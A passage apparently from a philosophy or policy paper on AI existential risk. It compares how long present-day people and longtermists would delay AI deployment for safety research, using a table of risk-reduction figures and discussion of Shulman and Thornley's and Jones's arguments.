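| 50%, falling by 20% | 46 to 47 points | 50 points | 92% to 94% |
| 20%, falling by 20% | 16 to 17 points | 20 points | 81% to 86% |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 12 to 14 points | 20 points | 60% to 71% |
| 5%, falling by 20% | 1 to 2 points | 5 points | 21% to 41% |
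| 20%, falling by 1% | none | 17 points | none |

"Almost as much" describes the first two rows well but the last two poorly. When research is slow or the risk starts low, living people who hope for very long lives soon stop waiting, and most of the danger remains.

The claim is much stronger if AI's benefits are modest. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, and ignoring its economic benefits, living people should keep waiting until another year of research reduces the risk by less than about 0.1 points. They would then achieve over 90% of the longtermist's risk reduction in the first four rows, and at least 60% in the last. Their interests therefore diverge further from the longtermist's as AI's benefits to them increase.

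Spending raises the same difficulty. When the units in Jones's model match, living people who face a 1% risk should spend nothing on reducing it, because each dollar reduces it too little. A longtermist would spend heavily to reduce the risk as far as money can. Shulman and Thornley could answer that the first few billion dollars surely achieve more than Jones assumes. They are probably right, but this supports spending only those first few billion.

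Unlike the laboratories and the warning system, measures to reduce AI risk can also reinforce one another. Safety research does little good if companies release AI systems before they can use it, and a pause achieves little if nobody does research in the meantime. A government that funds only the cheaper measure may therefore lose much of the benefit of both.

Even a small gap matters far more to a longtermist. In the second row, living people launch when the risk is 3% to 4%. That risk means about 250 to 330 million expected deaths among people alive today, but an expected loss of 3 to 4 trillion lives if 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade their fellow citizens rather than urge governments to go beyond what those citizens would support. If enough people would give up some of AI's benefits for the sake of later generations, that willingness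 could count in favour of a longer wait in a cost-benefit analysis, just as a willingness to pay $5 a year could count in favour of a refuge.
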